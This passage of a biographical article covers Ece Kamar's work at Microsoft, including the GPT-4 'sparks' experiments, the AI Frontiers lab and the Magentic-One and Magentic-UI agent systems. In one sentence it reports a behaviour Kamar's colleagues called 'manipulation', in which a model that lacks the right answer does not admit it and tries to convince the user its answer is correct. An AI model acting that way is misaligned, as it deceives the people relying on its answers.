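Kamar has also been a technical adviser to Aether, Microsoft's internal committee on AI, ethics and effects in engineering and research. The committee advises the company on the risks and ethics of its AI work. Microsoft does not say when Kamar was appointed or what she advised on.

Microsoft Research goes further in its profile of her, calling her "instrumental in building the Responsible AI efforts inside Microsoft". That is plausible, given her research and her post at Aether, but it is an employer's praise, and Microsoft Research does not connect it to any particular policy, product decision or tool. The profile also features a webinar on open-source tools for finding and fixing failures in machine-learning systems, but does not describe her part in those tools. The papers on blind spots, updates and side effects are firmer evidence of her contribution because they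 name their authors and describe their methods, though they do not establish that Microsoft's product teams adopted those methods.

### AI100 and professional service

Outside the company, Kamar served on the first study panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project launched in 2014 to follow AI and its effects on society over the long term. The Computing Research Association (CRA, 2016) credits Horvitz with inspiring the project. According to AAAS's *Life in 2030* (2017), the project's standing committee forms a new panel every five years to assess the state of the field.

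The computer scientist Peter Stone chaired the first panel, whose 17 members included scholars of law and economics. Some of the other members have links to Kamar's research. Sarit Kraus had developed SharedPlans with Grosz, and Julie Shah later worked with Kamar on blind spots. The panel's report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), considers how AI might affect a typical North American city in eight areas, including transportation, health care, education and public safety. All 17 members signed it as joint authors, so readers can't tell from its conclusions what Kamar in particular argued for.

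*Ece Kamar*, an undated Crowdsourcing Week speaker biography from her time as a researcher, also lists her as a member of the Future of Computing initiative of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. It mentions that she served on the program committees of unnamed AI conferences and as an area chair, a senior role in choosing papers. Her Microsoft Research profile lists her, also without dates, as affiliate faculty at the University of Washington and adjunct faculty at Sabancı University.

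According to Saisubramanian's slides, the 2020 paper on side effects won a Distinguished Paper Award at IJCAI, a major international AI conference. Oregon State University's page *Sandhya Saisubramanian* also lists a 2020 award of that name, without the paper's title. IJCAI's *Award Winners* page for that year covers only awards for researchers' careers, so it can't be used to check the claim.

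## Leading AI Frontiers, 2023 to 2026

### Early access to GPT-4

In September 2022, about six months before GPT-4's public release, visitors to Microsoft's Redmond campus demonstrated it there. GPT-4 is a large language model, trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Microsoft then gave a few of its researchers access, on condition that they kept it secret. Kamar and three of her colleagues tell the story in interviews on *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a 2023 radio program from This American Life.

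The researchers wanted to know whether GPT-4 could reason through problems or only repeat its training text. That text probably included large parts of the internet, so they made up tasks that were unlikely to appear in it. Sébastien Bubeck asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. ChatGPT, which ran on an older model, suggested putting the eggs on top of the nail. GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs in a three-by-three square on the book and laying the laptop over them.

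Bubeck also asked GPT-4 to write code that would draw a unicorn. When he showed Kamar the crude pink result, she assumed the model had memorized a picture. So the researchers removed the horn from the code, turned the animal to face the other way, and asked a fresh session of GPT-4 to add a horn. This was a better test than the original drawing, because a memorized unicorn would have been little help. GPT-4 put the horn on the head, and Kamar was surprised that a model trained on language could locate the head.

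In a paper describing the experiments, Kamar and 13 other researchers concluded that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. Their examples were striking, but several researchers who read the paper told the program that proving intelligence would take many more experiments. GPT-4 also played tic-tac-toe badly, made basic mistakes in arithmetic, and confidently gave the wrong location for a McDonald's in the Seattle airport.

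Kamar gave her own account on April 13, 2023, on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers*, which has the same name as the lab she later led. She had not expected to see such abilities for many years. The same model could write code, help with academic papers, and produce a poem in Turkish about the sunset in Cappadocia, and users could keep correcting the result. It could reason through several steps, but she said it was "not a planner yet".

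Her main worry was hallucination, the tendency of these models to produce fluent but false statements. She also described a problem her colleagues called "manipulation", in which a model that lacks the right answer may not admit it and may even try to convince the user that its answer is correct.

Kamar thought much of the remedy for hallucinations lay outside the model. She distinguished the model, which turns inputs into outputs and has no purpose of its own, from the system that people build around it for a purpose. The system can, for example, give the model search results to work from or instruct it to cite a source for every fact so that the user can check. Her team also had GPT-4 simulate conversations based on common queries and look for hallucinations in them, and people reviewed the results. For serious risks, such as wrong answers to health questions, she wanted people to test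 the system directly.

Kamar was already describing the kind of system her lab would work on. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot could suggest the next lines of a program, but it had no information about a developer's habits and did not learn from feedback. She wanted "agents" that would identify what their users needed, act for them, and learn from how useful the help had been. This applied her older idea of hybrid intelligence to a much more capable model.

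### A lab for larger projects

The term "AI agent" now commonly means a system that takes actions, such as browsing the web or running code, to complete a task. It usually has a language model at its core. Building a good agent takes more people and computing power than one researcher normally has, which was part of the reason Microsoft created AI Frontiers.

John Langford, a machine-learning researcher in New York who helped organize the lab, explains its origin in *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026). After ChatGPT's release, he thought Microsoft Research was too loosely organized to compete. A person working alone on a clever idea was likely to finish late and couldn't build strong enough baselines, the existing methods that a new idea has to beat to be convincing. Several colleagues agreed, and they set up a group to work on shared projects.

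The AI Frontiers lab was founded in October 2023, according to its Microsoft Research web page, *AI Frontiers* (2024). Langford estimated that the lab had about 50 people. He recalled that decisions came from "the messy middle" rather than from the top or the bottom, that some disagreements were hard to resolve, and that the lab was often very short of computing power.

Microsoft Research first described the lab's mission as expanding the "pareto frontier" of capability, efficiency and safety. A Pareto frontier is the set of best available trade-offs, where any gain in one quality means a loss in another. Expanding it could mean, for example, making a model more capable without making it more expensive to run or less safe. Later versions of the lab's page focus mostly on making agents more capable and reliable, and on redesigning work around them.

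Rafah Hosn, a product manager who worked under Kamar, said in an interview with Microsoft Research that a team could once test an invention for three months and then take a year to turn it into a product. Now, she said, four other innovations would overtake it in the first three months. She still wanted the lab's enthusiasm to come with some skepticism.

Kamar led the lab under several titles. By April 2024, Microsoft Research listed her as vice president and lab director. In December 2024, Tech Brew's *Microsoft researcher on the future of AI agents* described her as managing director. By November 2026, the lab's page listed her as corporate vice president and lab director, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026). "Managing director" and "lab director" seem to be the same job. The change from vice president to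 corporate vice president looks like a promotion, but Microsoft's pages do not give its date.

The lab's best-known product is AutoGen, an open-source framework from late 2023 for building programs in which several agents divide up a task. The lab also produced:

- Phi, a family of small language models
- Fara, a series of models that operate a computer
- Magentic-One, a team of agents for general tasks
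- Magentic-UI, an interface through which people work with such a team
- Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market for studying how agents trade

In New York, Langford and others worked on more basic questions about how models learn. One result was the Full Bandwidth Transformer, a design meant to make a model of a given size more capable.

As director, Kamar was responsible for the whole program, though she did not necessarily design each system in it. She co-authored the papers on Magentic-One and Magentic-UI, but Microsoft Research's author list for the June 2026 paper on Fara-1.5 does not include her.

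### How Magentic-One plans and replans

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of five agents. One, the Orchestrator, directs the other four: WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads files, Coder writes programs and ComputerTerminal runs them. Kamar is named as one of four program leads, and others led the research.

If a user asks for a short slide presentation on last month's AI safety papers, the Orchestrator begins with a "task ledger", a set of notes in four parts: facts it has been given or has verified, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. Keeping the guesses separate lets the agents use information the language model seems to have memorized without treating it as established. The Orchestrator then writes a plan in ordinary sentences, which the agents don't have to follow exactly, and assigns each step to one of them. WebSurfer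 might find and download the papers, FileSurfer extract the main points, and Coder write a program that makes the slides.

Before each action, the Orchestrator answers five questions:

1. Is the task finished?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What should that agent be told to do?

If the team is repeating itself or has stopped making progress, the Orchestrator adds one to a counter. In the experiments, the team could continue until the counter exceeded two. For example, if WebSurfer keeps returning to a journal's website that demands a password, the team can carry on after the first two failures, since a retry might work. After the third, the Orchestrator considers what went wrong and what it has learned, updates the ledger, and writes a new plan, perhaps to look for free copies elsewhere. All the agents then clear their working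 memory and start on the new plan.

This continues until the Orchestrator judges that the task is finished or the team reaches a limit on time or attempts. The Orchestrator then gives its answer, or its best guess if it has none.

The division of labor also simplifies each choice. The Orchestrator decides only that the team needs the browser, and WebSurfer decides whether to click or scroll. Fourney and colleagues compare this to telephone technical support, where the expert knows what to do but relies on the caller to do it and describe the screen.

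The Magentic-One paper also notes that the problem can be treated as a partially observable Markov decision process, a version of the model from Kamar's thesis in which the system sees only part of the situation. The programs in the thesis calculated the expected value of each action, whereas in Magentic-One a language model answers the five questions in words. This lets the team attempt tasks for which nobody could write down the probabilities, but the team stops if the model wrongly decides that a task is finished.

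The researchers tested the team on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. It completed 38% of the tasks in GAIA, which mix web research with skills like data analysis and coding, and 32.8% of those in WebArena, which take place on imitation websites. Its accuracy on AssistantBench was 27.7%. These results were "statistically competitive" with the best systems of the time, including some built for a single benchmark, and the researchers did not have to change the team between tests.

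The scores are from November 2024 and are weak evidence of what agents could do in late 2026. By then, AI models had largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard even in 2025.

### Bringing the user into the team

Magentic-One worked alone once it had its instructions. In *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), Kamar and 19 co-authors involved the user in the work. They were cautious about agents acting alone because the agents often failed and some of their actions, such as spending money or revealing private data, could not be undone. They also acknowledged that adding a person does not always help. Many studies had found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, because the people trusted the AI too much or too little.

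Their example is an employee who wants to book a shuttle to work. The agent proposes a plan, and the employee edits it to correct the booking link and the pick-up point. While the agent works, the employee takes over the browser to choose a different seat, then hands it back. The agent asks for payment details and for approval before booking. Meanwhile, the employee has another session running on a different task. At the end, the employee can review the agent's actions to check the booking, and save the plan for next time.

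Agreeing on the plan first is meant to prevent mistakes that could take much longer to fix later. If someone asks for a laptop charger, the agent may reasonably plan to search Amazon, but the user may know that only the manufacturer sells the official one. The user can correct this with one edit to the plan, before the agent spends half an hour on the wrong site.

During a task, the agent has to decide when to interrupt the user, a question Kamar had studied at Harvard. Her program calculated whether the benefits of interrupting outweighed the drawbacks. Magentic-UI's Orchestrator instead treats the user as another member of the team and relies on a written description of when to call on them. The description allows it to ask clarifying questions, or to ask for help after the other agents have failed. This rule is less exact than Kamar's, but the system can handle far more kinds of task than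 the board game in her experiment. Mozannar and colleagues arrived at the wording by trying out the system informally. They had no data showing when an interruption would have been right, and they considered this the main obstacle to improving the rule.

The researchers evaluated Magentic-UI in four ways. They measured how well it completed tasks alone on GAIA, AssistantBench and two other benchmarks, ran GAIA again with a simulated user who could help, observed real people using the system, and carried out targeted safety and security tests. They concluded that it had the potential to make work with agents safer and more efficient. Researchers can use the simulated user to compare different rules for interrupting, but not to measure how an interruption affects a person, because a program is never busy or annoyed.

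Running several agents at once could make even unreliable ones useful, since a person can finish work the agents have started. Mozannar and colleagues point out that the number of agents a person can supervise limits this approach.

### What agents still need

In the December 2024 interview with Tech Brew, Kamar said that the best systems her lab was building could reliably do 30% to 35% of the tasks it gave them, compared with about 85% for a person. She did not name the tests, but the range fits Magentic-One's three scores, which average about 33%. She expected better models, memory and learning to start closing the gap within a year.

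Kamar had other conditions besides reliability. An agent that buys a plane ticket has to buy the right one, and agents that deal with other companies' agents need ways to identify each other and determine what they may share. She also wanted agents to remember corrections, because she thought people would come to trust them as they trust a colleague who, once corrected, does the job as asked the next time.

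Kamar said that people had to be in charge until agents were almost perfect. They needed to understand what an agent was doing and be able to correct, accept or reject its actions, and no agent should be able to override them. This argument weakens as agents make fewer mistakes. Seven months later, Mozannar and colleagues went further, arguing that people would still be essential when agents became more capable and reliable, partly to settle unforeseen ambiguities and partly to preserve "human agency", people's control over their own affairs. The second reason would still apply if agents scored better on benchmarks. The paper has 20 authors, so it is weaker evidence of Kamar's own view than the interview.

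She was less definite about scaling, or improving models by making them larger and training them on more data. She told Tech Brew that she had no data on whether its returns were diminishing. She thought any progress in the models helped, but she saw a model as one component of a system and expected other methods to add to what scaling could do. She also thought that small models trained for one role could often replace a large general one, since an agent that only browses the web, for example, does not need to know medicine.

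### The move to Microsoft AI

In early 2026, GeekWire reported that Peter Lee was stepping aside as head of Microsoft Research and that Igor Tsyganskiy, the company's chief information security officer, would take over. In September, Microsoft moved AI Frontiers from Microsoft Research to Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models and consumer AI products.

The company described the move in a short notice dated September 14 on Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* page. It called the division "a natural fit" and promised that the lab would pursue the same goal there, research on agents and models, and that more news about the transition would follow.

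Langford published a very different account on November 6, after leaving the company. He wrote that the lab's members had not consented to the move and that AI Frontiers was over. He accepted that merging two AI groups could make sense, and that each was ahead of the other in some areas. But he objected to the Microsoft AI leaders who had come from the start-up Inflection. He thought they believed in scaling and were "aggressively not" interested in research. He wrote that most of the effort in such a place goes into obtaining and refining data, which was far from his group's work, and that he could not get his own work used there or even seriously considered.

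He conceded that larger models make better predictions and that a business can forecast the returns to scale more easily than the returns to research, but he thought the returns to research were large. He cited experiments at ByteDance which suggested that a variant of the Full Bandwidth Transformer might match a model twice its size. If so, it could make models much cheaper to train and run. EconoTimes gives a more modest result from the paper Langford co-wrote on the original design. Models with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) did as well, or nearly as well, as standard ones trained on about 50% more text. The leading models have far more parameters, so the result doesn't show how much the method would save at full size.

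Langford's account is valuable because he was there, but he was also defending his own research. Microsoft AI was hiring researchers, which complicates his account. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* describes the recruits, who came from a nonprofit institute in Seattle, as people whose work centers on building and advancing AI models. This does not refute him, because they may have been hired to work on scaling.

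The two accounts may also describe different things. EconoTimes notes that Langford did not specify whether "over" meant the group he helped organize or the whole lab. A team can keep its name and projects after most of its founders leave. Microsoft has not said how many of the roughly 50 people stayed.

Langford wrote that every other member of the founding leadership team "seems to have come to a similar conclusion". He does not name Kamar, but as the lab's director she was probably on that team. His wording is tentative, and it could mean that the others had left, planned to leave, or only agreed with him about Microsoft AI.

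It is unclear from the public record whether Kamar still leads the lab or has left Microsoft. The lab's page still listed her as its director in mid-November, according to EconoTimes. An author page on Microsoft's Azure site, which carried an advertisement for a conference that month, listed her as a Distinguished Scientist and managing director of the AI Frontiers lab "at Microsoft Research", although the lab was no longer there. Companies are often slow to update such pages. Kamar does not appear to have commented publicly on the move or announced a new post.
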